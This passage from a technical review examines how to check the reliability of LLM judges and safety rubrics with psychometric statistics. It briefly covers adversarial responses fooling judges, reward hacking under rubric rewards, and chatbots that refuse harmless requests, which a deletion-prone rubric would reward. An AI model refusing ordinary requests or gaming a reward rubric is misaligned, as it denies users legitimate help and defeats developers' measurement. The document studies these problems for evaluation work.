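Zhu addresses this by computing every statistic twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on gold labels for the same responses. The gold-label figure is what a perfect judge would have produced. If a criterion has an item-total correlation of 0.10 on both, better judging won't raise it. If the correlation is 0.10 on the judge's verdicts and 0.50 on the gold labels, the criterion is sound but the judge's verdicts on it are unreliable.

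The check also shows that some statistics that look like accuracy measure something else. With a pass mark of five facts out of ten, Claude's pass/fail decisions matched the gold decisions 92.8% of the time. Yet the *dependability index*, which test designers use for exams with a pass mark, was only 0.60 for Claude's verdicts and 0.54 for the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. *Livingston-Lewis accuracy*, another standard measure, was 0.81 for Claude and 0.78 for the gold verdicts. It treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error, so even a perfect judge scores below 1.

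The judge's error rates, especially for each criterion separately, are more useful than a match between the two figures. Claude's KR-20 matched despite 85 wrong verdicts, so a match doesn't show that the judge is accurate. Claude marked 10.4% of absent facts as present and only 0.1% of present facts as absent. It passed one answer about refrigerators on the expansion valve criterion, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

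The 13 questions had 130 criteria, and five of them accounted for 25 of Claude's 85 errors. Each criterion had about 14 verdicts, so Claude was wrong on roughly 36% of the verdicts for those five and 3.5% of the rest. Some of this gap arises because the five were picked afterwards as the worst, but 85 errors scattered at random would have fallen on about 62 criteria, and these fell on only 34. An average error rate under 5% can therefore hide a few criteria on which the judge is close to useless.

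Real rubrics would probably produce more errors than this one, because Zhu's answers repeated the facts word for word, which made the facts easy to spot. The analysis also leaves out 30 of the 210 answers because Claude's output for them was unreadable. Counting the verdicts on all 30 as wrong would raise the error rate to 18.3%.

### Treating prompt wordings as test items

Many developers have no gold labels, but they can change the judge's instructions and see whether the scores change. Choi and colleagues build a reliability test on this idea. They give a judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They treat each version as an exam question.

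Because the judges give marks on a scale, the study uses the *graded response model*, which extends the two-parameter model to more than two scores. The chance that response $i$ gets a score of at least $k$ under wording $p$ is

$$P(Y_{ip} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_p(z_i-b_{pk})}}$$

Each wording has its own discrimination $a_p$ and thresholds $b_{pk}$. The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more. A response's quality $z_i$ is the same under all four wordings.

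Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. For the first, they group the responses by score and measure how much the estimated quality varies within the groups. They repeat this for every wording and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. The resulting $C_V$ is low if a given score covers a similar range of quality however the prompt is worded, and they accept values up to 0.1. The second measure, *marginal reliability*, compares the spread of the quality estimates $\hat z_i$ with their uncertainty $\sigma_i^2$:

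$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z_i) + \mathrm{mean}(\sigma_i^2)}$$

They require $\rho$ to be at least 0.7 and take a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

None of the seven language models tested met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on news summaries, with a $C_V$ of 0.05 or 0.06 on three of the four criteria and a $\rho$ of at least 0.90 on all four. More detailed definitions of the criteria often made scores more consistent across wordings. Asking for reasoning before the score helped several models but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria for chat replies.

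A judge can pass the reliability test and still be wrong. When the models rated generated images, their scores were repeatable, with $\rho$ between 0.80 and 0.96, but had almost no correlation with human scores.

Zhu objects to the 0.7 threshold because $\rho$ also depends on how much the responses differ. The lowest values in the study were for a yes/no criterion, whether a chat reply was understandable, where $\rho$ was 0.34 to 0.53 across all seven judges. If a perfectly consistent judge gives each reply the same verdict under all four wordings, the model can only sort replies into two groups. With very steep curves, $\rho$ is then about 0.64 when half the replies pass, 0.34 when 90% pass and 0.07 when 99% pass. Less steep curves give slightly higher values. We would therefore expect low figures for understandability even from consistent judges if most of the replies were understandable.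 A perfectly consistent judge would fall far below the threshold on a ban on threats, because nearly every reply would pass.

The scoring scale also affects $\rho$. When the same judges rated the naturalness of replies, $\rho$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three possible scores and from 0.91 to 0.95 with five. A fixed threshold means little, because reliability also depends on how it is calculated. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) calculated marginal reliability for 889 data sets from tests of people in two standard ways, with medians of 0.86 and 0.80. The study concludes that reliability is specific to each use of a test with particular people, so a figure from an earlier study can't replace a new calculation.

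### Rewording a safety policy

The changes in Choi's prompts were small, but Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote whole safety policies. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Some rewrites made changes that kept the meaning, such as moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the start of the policy. Three people had to agree that these rewrites preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other features. Other rewrites deliberately made a strict policy lenient.

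Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input, so Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between those runs.

| Judge | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Further changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
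| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | -0.8% | 59.0% |

Almost every change in the last column went from unsafe to safe, as it should. Among the equivalent rewrites, moving exceptions had the largest effect, changing a further 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges react much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that they react to both "with comparable strength".

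They also measure the share of changed verdicts that involved both an equivalent rewrite and a case whose human labels were the same under strict and lenient standards. It was 18% to 43% for the four smaller judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge. The GPT-5.6-sol figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because that judge changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun. Ordinary inconsistency could explain the whole figure.

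Checking whether judges change their verdicts on the same cases helps to distinguish vague wording from an unreliable judge. If the policy were ambiguous about certain cases, different judges should have trouble with the same ones, as the Thai examiners did. But for every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. Most of the instability therefore came from the individual judges. The ranking of judges also changed with the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of changes under the first policy and the largest under a second one, so a developer has to test the judge on the rubric actually in use.

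Rerunning the judge with the same prompt reveals much less about its reliability than changing the prompt's wording does. Yazdani and colleagues found that repeated verdicts on the same response and criterion agreed about 95% of the time. In an early trial, Zhu's judge gave 20 responses identical scores on both runs, which would give a reliability of 1.000 even if every score were wrong. Zhu recommends scoring all the responses under several paraphrases of the instruction and estimating how much of the variance comes from the wording. Three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate. In simulations where the reliability for a single wording averaged 0.865, 90% of individual studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99.

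### What a second judge can reveal

If two judges disagree on a criterion, at least one of them is wrong or the wording allows both answers. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both judges may have made the same mistake.

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether disagreement between judges can guide repairs to a rubric. The judges, five language models from three companies, applied each part of a rubric to a small set of responses. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the parts on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other parts, chosen at random. The study used news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and chat replies, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

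On the summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, whereas rewriting random parts left it at 0.572, so the judges' disagreement did indicate where the wording mattered. But the judges' average score moved no closer to the experts' ratings. The rank correlation between the two was 0.501 before the rewrite and 0.494 after it, with a 95% interval for the change of -0.037 to 0.021. The rewriting model could detect that a sentence had two readings but had no information about which one the experts held.

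Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on the other two data sets. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the responses tested. On all three data sets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones, though chance could explain each difference.

A preliminary test for the same study found an error that matters for safety rubrics because many of their criteria are prohibitions. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it contains no follow-up questions for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a correct explanation of why a response made up of follow-up questions should fail, but then recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna also recorded a pass, so comparing the two judges' verdicts would have shown perfect agreement, but reading Haiku's explanation revealed the error.

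Different judges often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the human-labelled verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect noisy labels or rating habits that the written criteria didn't mention, but a second judge would have caught very few of them.

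Judges share people's standards more closely on some criteria than on others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
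| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The figures are average correlations. The judges came closest to the human level on task quality, the only one of the three criteria with requirements a rater could verify. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each judge with the average of the three raters, the last figure would have been 0.519, and the judges would have seemed better than people. Averaging removes some of the raters' noise, so the average is easier to match than a single rater.

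Agreement between judges also depends on the responses. With their Autorubric software, Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply 931 criteria to reports from three AI research systems. The two models' kappa was 0.654 on the weakest system's reports and 0.398 on the strongest system's. And agreement doesn't measure resistance to attack. In *PReMISE*, revising rubrics cut the rate at which adversarial responses fooled the judges from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

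### Criteria that are hard for judges but not for people

Using people as the second judge shows whether a difficulty is specific to language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 language models, all scoring the same 1,600 summaries on four criteria. For each summary and criterion, the study then averaged the absolute differences between the actual ratings and the fitted model's predictions, and called this average *residual hardness*.

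People and language models found different cases hard. The residual hardness for the two groups had a correlation of only 0.145 over the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. The table shows the share of summaries whose hardness was above the median for each group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
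| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

When the comparison was restricted to the three expert raters and the seven largest language models, the two groups agreed much better about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.688, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092. A developer therefore can't assume that a criterion people agree on will be easy for the judge. The result for consistency is the more worrying one, because many safety criteria require something closer to checking a summary against its source than to judging its flow.

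Residual hardness doesn't isolate rater errors, though, because large residuals may also come from the model's assumption that each summary has a single quality level across all criteria. A well-written summary with false claims will get a lower consistency rating than predicted even if every rater is right.

### Choosing what to collect

In the invented example, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.20 with the rest of the rubric. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in any further data the developer collects.

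| Explanation | Gold labels replace the verdicts | The developer clarifies the wording | The responses differ more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak criterion | 0.20 | 0.20 | Little change |
| Unreliable judge | 1.00 | 0.20 | Little change |
| Vague wording | 1.00 | Up to 1.00 | Little change |
| Similar responses | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Gold labels are the best place to start because they show whether the judge's verdicts are the problem. A modest number is enough to find the worst criteria. If a judge is wrong on 10% of a criterion's verdicts, 30 random labels have only a 4% chance of revealing no errors. Ten reused safety rules would therefore need 300 labels. When the labels and verdicts conflict, a second judge and a few paraphrases of the criterion help show whether the wording or the judge is at fault. Labelers need to know what the developer meant by the criterion, or they may misread it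 in the same way as the judge.

Labelling randomly chosen responses works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses break a rule, and the judge catches 90 of them but wrongly fails 1% of the compliant responses. It then fails 189 responses, and fewer than half of those are real violations. Labelling all 189 would expose the false alarms, but finding the ten missed violations among the 9,811 passes would take about a thousand random labels for each one.

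Writing responses that break the rule on purpose, as Zhu did with missing facts, takes less effort. It also supplies gold labels and widens the range of responses. Some of the violations should be subtle, since a judge that catches every blatant threat may still miss a veiled one. These responses should be left out of the table used to describe ordinary training, because the added spread would raise KR-20 and the item-total correlations above their values for the chatbot's own responses.

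## Whether safety criteria measure one thing

A criterion can look weak even when every verdict on it is right, because it measures a different quality from the rest of the rubric. Anyone who judges criteria by the item-total correlation or a single discrimination parameter assumes that they all measure one underlying quality. That assumption is doubtful for safety, because a chatbot can get better at refusing harmful requests while getting worse at answering harmless ones. The easiest way to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more of everything.

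### Four refusal criteria and one on harmless requests

Suppose a developer compares many versions of a chatbot on five criteria. Four grade how reliably a version refuses harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. The fifth grades how reliably it answers harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program. Each refusal score correlates at 0.8 with the version's strictness, and the fifth score correlates at 0.8 with its willingness to help. All five criteria therefore measure their respective qualities equally well.

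Any two refusal criteria then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between strictness and willingness to help, the fifth criterion correlates with each refusal criterion at $0.64\varphi$. Its corrected item-total correlation is

$$r_5 = \frac{4 \times 0.64\,\varphi}{\sqrt{4 + 12 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.75\,\varphi$$

The last column of the table shows the discrimination the fifth criterion would have if the developer turned the scores into pass/fail verdicts and fitted a model with one quality. Each refusal criterion would have a discrimination of about 2.3.

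| Correlation between strictness and helping | Item-total, each refusal criterion | Item-total, harmless requests | Discrimination, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| -0.7 | 0.65 | -0.52 | -1.1 |

The fifth criterion's values depend entirely on how the quality it measures relates to the one the other four measure. If the developer deletes it for having a negative value, a chatbot that refuses everything will get full marks. Even if the developer keeps it and weights all five criteria equally, that chatbot scores 0.8.

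A model with one quality fits these five criteria perfectly because it treats strictness as the quality and everything else in the fifth score as noise, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. To show that the fifth criterion measures something real, the developer needs a second criterion on harmless requests. The two would correlate at 0.64, whereas a model based on strictness alone would predict 0.31 when $\varphi$ is -0.7. Each would still have an item-total correlation of -0.38 with the whole rubric.

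### Eight benchmarks and three factors

*Factor analysis* generalises this comparison by finding a small number of hidden qualities, called factors, that can reproduce a table of correlations. Each score has a *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. With a single factor, the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings. Large departures mean that one factor is not enough.

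Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this method to their eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each of 134 language models eight ability estimates, and then analysed the correlations between the abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, and values below 0.06 count as a close fit. No solution had a close fit by RMSEA, and only the three-factor solution passed the usual threshold of 0.95 on the CFI, another index of fit.

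| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless prompts that look harmful. Models' abilities on it correlated at -0.67 to -0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlated with each other at 0.89. If an analyst standardised the three scores and treated them as a three-item rubric, OR-Bench-Hard would have an item-total correlation of -0.74. The two refusal benchmarks would have item-total correlations of only 0.15 and 0.32, despite their close agreement, because the total for each includes OR-Bench-Hard.

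Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes all three scores agree. With that change, 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the models' ranking on the combined score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The new total measures strictness consistently, but it would be a bad reward because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score highest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

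The number of qualities is less certain than the trade-off. When they fitted statistical models with several qualities directly to the 5,055 prompts, the one with two had the best BIC. Adding a second quality greatly improved predictions for held-out models, adding a third improved them further by about half as much, and adding a fourth helped little. They conclude firmly only that there are at least two.

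The grouping also follows the scoring methods. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set that use string matching, and all four benchmarks on the strictness factor use language-model judges. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so its content would place it with HarmBench. The third factor may therefore partly reflect how string matching handles differences in models' phrasing.

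We can only infer how these results apply to rubrics, because the rows here are models and the items are prompts. A prompt is usually either harmful or harmless, so the responses to one prompt rarely show the whole trade-off. The trade-off would be visible in a table that pools many prompts for each chatbot version, as in the worked example. It might also appear on borderline requests, where "gives no dangerous detail" can conflict with "answers the legitimate question". Some of the correlation between benchmarks presumably reflects differences in developers' policies, and eight responses from one model don't differ in that way.

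A judge may also group criteria differently from people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria for judging summaries. In the experts' scores, coherence agreed with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43), while the other pairs had slightly negative values. Two language-model judges kept the four criteria about as distinct as the experts did but grouped them differently. Alpha also falls when two criteria have different average scores, so the groups may partly reflect which criteria are easier to score well on. Still, a factor analysis of a judge's verdicts may not describe human standards.

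### How graph methods find clusters and duplicates

Factor analysis becomes harder to read as the number of criteria grows. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, proposed drawing the criteria as a network and looking for clusters. Each criterion is a node. The edge between two nodes is their *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other criteria. If $K$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the partial correlation between criteria $i$ and $j$ is

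$$e_{ij} = -\frac{k_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_{ii}\,k_{jj}}}$$

Exploratory graph analysis (EGA) shrinks these edges with a penalty that sets the smallest to exactly zero. It tries 100 penalty strengths and keeps the network with the best balance of fit and simplicity. The Walktrap algorithm then finds clusters by taking random walks along the edges, since a walk tends to stay inside a densely connected group. Golino and Epskamp interpret each cluster as one latent quality. But *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance*, which used the method on a questionnaire, notes that a cluster doesn't necessarily have a common cause.

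Near-duplicate items can make EGA find too many dimensions, so analysts look for them first. *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* gives the example of two items, one about liking social events and one about liking parties, which may form their own small cluster instead of joining the other extraversion items.

*Unique variable analysis* (UVA) does this by measuring how far two nodes share the same connections. The measure, called weighted topological overlap, is

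$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\sum_u e_{iu}e_{uj} + e_{ij}}{\min(s_i, s_j) + 1 - |e_{ij}|}$$

where $u$ runs over the other nodes and $s_i$ is the sum of the absolute edges at node $i$. EGAnet's *Unique Variable Analysis*, the help page for a software version, recommends treating pairs above 0.25 as redundant. The analyst can then remove all but one, add or average them, or replace three or more with a fitted latent variable.

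Suppose the developer adds a reworded copy of one refusal criterion to the four in the example, and the copy's scores correlate at 0.95 with the original's. The original and its copy have a partial correlation of 0.89 and an overlap of 0.75. Any two of the other three criteria have a partial correlation of 0.27 and an overlap of 0.26. UVA flags the copy easily, but without the penalty's shrinkage it would also flag the other three criteria, which cover different harms, because their overlap is just above the cut-off. A fixed cut-off is therefore risky in a short rubric whose criteria are closely related.

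### C3AI and the reduction to 15 principles

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to constitutions. They assembled 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation and surveys of human values. For each principle, they had Llama-3-8B choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations and recorded whether its choice matched the human one.

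The choices matched 57.8% of the time on average. The rate was highest, at 62.5%, for the principle about helping users care for people close to them, and lowest, at 51.1%, for the one about not building a relationship with the user. Positively worded principles matched more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The paper describes them as 27% more likely to match, but 27% is the increase in the odds, which would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%. Principles about actions matched slightly more often than those about traits (odds ratio of 0.95 for traits relative to actions).

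The comparison mixes the effect of wording with the effect of subject matter. Kyrychenko and colleagues classified existing principles instead of writing each one in both positive and negative form, and the negative ones often concern different subjects, such as medical advice or claims to have a body. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to gain six points by rewording "does not threaten" as "is peaceful".

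The check on the judge also matters for interpreting the clusters. On 50 examples written for the check, Llama-3-8B chose the intended response 90.0% of the time under the matching principle and 77.1% of the time under principles written for other examples. Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the 77.1% to many principles also applying to the other questions. But a judge that mostly picks the better response overall, whatever the principle, would produce the same result, and would make unrelated principles correlate.

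Exploratory graph analysis (EGA) grouped the 185 principles into six clusters, which largely followed the source lists. Principles from the public consultation fell into one cluster, which combined truthfulness, support for democracy and a ban on financial advice. Detailed survey items on human values fell into another. Shared phrasing within each list may explain the clusters better than shared meaning.

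For the training experiment, Kyrychenko and colleagues started with the 58 Anthropic principles and 300 conversations from HH-RLHF. They kept the 15 principles that were not redundant, stayed in the same cluster across resamples of the data, and had sufficiently strong connections within that cluster. They then fine-tuned one model with all 58 principles and another with the 15, using 11,230 conversations.

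| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter constitution clearly did better on jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and about as well on everything else. This is good evidence that many of the 58 principles were unnecessary for these tests. It is weaker evidence for the selection method, because the study reports no model trained on 15 random principles. If each conversation used one principle, the shorter list also gave each principle about 750 training conversations instead of 190.

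Some obvious overlap remained. Four of the 15 principles are instructions to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, a non-Western tradition, people with a non-Western background, or people from less industrialised or capitalist countries. UVA detects redundancy from verdicts, so it can miss similarly worded principles when the judging is inconsistent. The estimated edges were also imprecise because there were only 300 conversations.

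Training had opposite effects on different principles. Another instance of Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's answers with the baseline's under each of the 58 principles. The model trained on 15 principles won 63.3% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and on caution about medical advice, but 21.0% on showing ethical awareness without condescension. Its average win rate was 45.9%, which on its own would suggest that training had slightly worsened adherence. The trained models had many of their worst results on principles about ethics, freedoms and rights, which had matched human choices best in the first analysis.

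### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give each quality its own scale and compute item-total correlations within each scale. This needs no complex model, but it needs several criteria per quality. If a rubric has only one criterion on harmless requests, the developer can't check it against other criteria for the same quality, however many responses they collect.

A multidimensional item response model keeps all the criteria together. It replaces the single quality with a list of qualities $\theta$ and gives each criterion a discrimination for each one:

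$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + \dots + d)}}$$

Here $d$ sets how easy the criterion is to pass. The model can represent a criterion that is a good measure of willingness to help but is unrelated to strictness, but each added quality requires another parameter per criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' largest version had about 25,000 parameters for 134 language models, and their split-half test had already shown how unstable even single discriminations can be with so few language models.

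Finding how many qualities the items measure also takes a lot of data. Golino and Epskamp simulated pass/fail items that measured four qualities, with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair of qualities. The table shows how often EGA found exactly four.

| Rows of data | Five items per quality | Ten items per quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 64% |
| 500 | 22% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

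Adding criteria helped more than adding rows. Parallel analysis is one of the methods Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to choose three factors. With five criteria per quality, it found four qualities in only 2% of simulated data sets with 100 rows and in none with 1,000 or 5,000. The simulated criteria had pass rates of about 50%, so criteria that are rarely violated would require more data.

Near-duplicates are easier to handle, because a developer can group criteria by wording before collecting any verdicts. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that equal weights give repeated credit when several criteria describe the same property. Duplicates also weaken some defences against reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random subset of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them.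 If a requirement appears three times and each copy has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear in 12.5% of steps. Removing the copies as a group raises this to 50%.

On science questions, removing about half the criteria individually raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, as graded by a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues report a further gain from removing similar criteria together. Their rubrics covered medicine and science, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated safety criteria.

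Merging similar criteria also has risks. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates. It argues that agreement between roles can indicate that a requirement is important, and that a model asked to merge criteria may introduce its own bias. Highly correlated criteria can also matter separately for some responses. In the consulting rubric, Asthana and colleagues found that three of the five criteria each sometimes blocked a report's acceptance on their own.

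## Deciding which criteria to keep, reweight or rewrite

After a statistic flags a criterion, a developer must decide whether to keep it, change its weight, rewrite it or delete it. Different statistics often support different decisions, as an invented data set with five pass/fail criteria illustrates. Raters chose the better response in each of 100 pairs, and a judge applied the criteria to all 200 responses. Failures on criterion D are rare but serious. Four of the rejected responses explain how to build a weapon.

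| Criterion | Preferred responses that pass | Rejected responses that pass | Entropy (nats) | Correlation with preference | ENCORE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contains no threats | 100 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 0.245 |
| B: answers only the harmless part of the request | 90 | 30 | 0.673 | 0.61 | 0.175 |
| C: strikes an appropriate tone | 50 | 50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.173 |
| D: gives no weapon instructions | 100 | 96 | 0.098 | 0.14 | 0.233 |
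| E: includes a safety warning | 40 | 70 | 0.688 | -0.30 | 0.174 |

B predicts the raters' choices well, but C predicts them no better than chance. ENCORE's entropy formula gives B and C almost the same weight, and gives the largest weight to A, which can't separate the two responses in any pair.

Li and colleagues' evidence for the formula came from graded scores. They consider constant scores unlikely from a capable judge, but say such scores may reflect its confidence that every response complies. That could well explain A's scores, but it doesn't justify giving A more influence than B.

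### What the other tools would report

The next table shows the other tools' results for the same verdicts. These results assume that a pair's two verdicts on a criterion are unrelated, and that verdicts on different criteria are unrelated within the preferred group and within the rejected group.

| Criterion | Preference accuracy, ties worth half | Preference accuracy without ties | Corrected item-total correlation | Discrimination | Variance weight |
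|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | undefined | undefined | no estimate | 0.00 |
| B | 80% | 95% | -0.11 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| D | 52% | 100% | 0.03 | infinite | 0.03 |
| E | 35% | 22% | -0.13 | -0.6 | 0.33 |

Preference accuracy requires human labels, and D's result depends almost entirely on how ties are counted, because D ties on 96 of the 100 pairs and ranks the other four correctly.

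The item-total correlation needs only a verdict on every criterion for each response, so it can be computed without labels. All the values are below the usual cut-off of 0.30. B, the best criterion, has a negative value because its total includes E, which tends to favour the opposite response.

The discriminations are estimated by assuming that preferred responses have a quality of 1 and rejected ones a quality of -1. Without that assumption, 200 responses would barely be enough to fit the model. Even with it, the discrimination of criterion D has no finite estimate, because none of the preferred responses fail D.

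Variance weights, the basis of DIVA, require only the verdicts. They give C the largest share and D almost nothing.

This table lacks the data for two checks. Testing for differential item functioning requires a group label for each response, such as its language, and a fair way to match responses on quality. Checking the judge requires gold labels. Without them, C's result could mean either that tone doesn't matter to the raters or that the judge can't assess it.

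### Rare violations and criteria that every response passes

Criterion A has a perfect record either because no response contained a threat or because the judge fails to detect threats. A developer can find out which by writing some threatening responses and having the judge grade them.

Even if the judge is reliable, 200 passes don't prove that the chatbot has stopped making threats. If the true violation rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 would contain no violations about 5% of the time. The medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step with eight responses each, so at that rate about eight of the 512 responses in each step would contain a threat.

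Responses may also all meet a criterion because training worked. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined cases in which a rubric no longer separated a model's responses. In almost all of them, every response now met all of the rubric's criteria, rather than being rejected.

When every response in a group gets the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion has no effect on a GRPO step under a weighted sum, so keeping it does no harm beyond using compute to judge it. If the chatbot starts violating the criterion again, the offending response will get a lower reward. Deleting the criterion would remove this penalty, and reducing its weight would weaken it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts training effort towards objectives with more room for improvement, but acknowledges that its method doesn't force the model to preserve what it has already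 learned. *RuACT* (2026) instead splits a criterion that every response passes into finer ones that share its weight. For example, a ban on threats might become separate bans on open and veiled threats.

D has a different problem, which Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe mathematically. Suppose a successful response must meet a criterion and also be good in other ways, and let $q$ be the share of unsuccessful responses that meet the criterion anyway. If the verdicts contain no errors, the chance that they rank a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half, is

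$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

For D, 96 of the 100 rejected responses pass, so $q = 0.96$ and the result is 0.52, which equals D's preference accuracy in the table. A perfect judge could not do better, so the low accuracy is not evidence against the criterion or the judge.

As a chatbot learns to meet a criterion, $q$ rises and this score falls towards 0.5. Cieślak and Łubiński observed this in a model they trained on school maths problems. A separate checker scored whether each answer had the required format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and the checker's score against overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51. But when they compared successes only with badly formatted answers, its score was above 0.99 before and after training.

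Developers who choose between versions of a criterion by overall success can therefore end up with the worse one. In a test on online comments, Cieślak and Łubiński defined success as the absence of both annoyance and gratitude, a combination they picked afterwards to demonstrate the effect. A scorer built to detect annoyance scored 0.68 at detecting it but only 0.44 against overall success. A scorer that also used information about gratitude was worse at detecting annoyance, at 0.57, but reached 0.68 against overall success. Similarly, a developer who picks the wording of D by preference accuracy may end up with a criterion that partly measures helpfulness.

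The four failures on D are also too few for any statistic to be conclusive. Even if D were unrelated to preference, all four would be in rejected responses about one time in 16. Reading the four responses is quicker and far more informative than calculating a statistic.

### Informativeness and importance

A verdict on B carries about 15 times as much information about preference as a verdict on D (0.205 nats against 0.014), but that doesn't make B more important. If one set of weapon instructions does as much harm as 100 failures on B, the four failures on D do five times as much harm as all 80 failures on B. The table of verdicts doesn't show how serious a failure is, so someone has to judge that.

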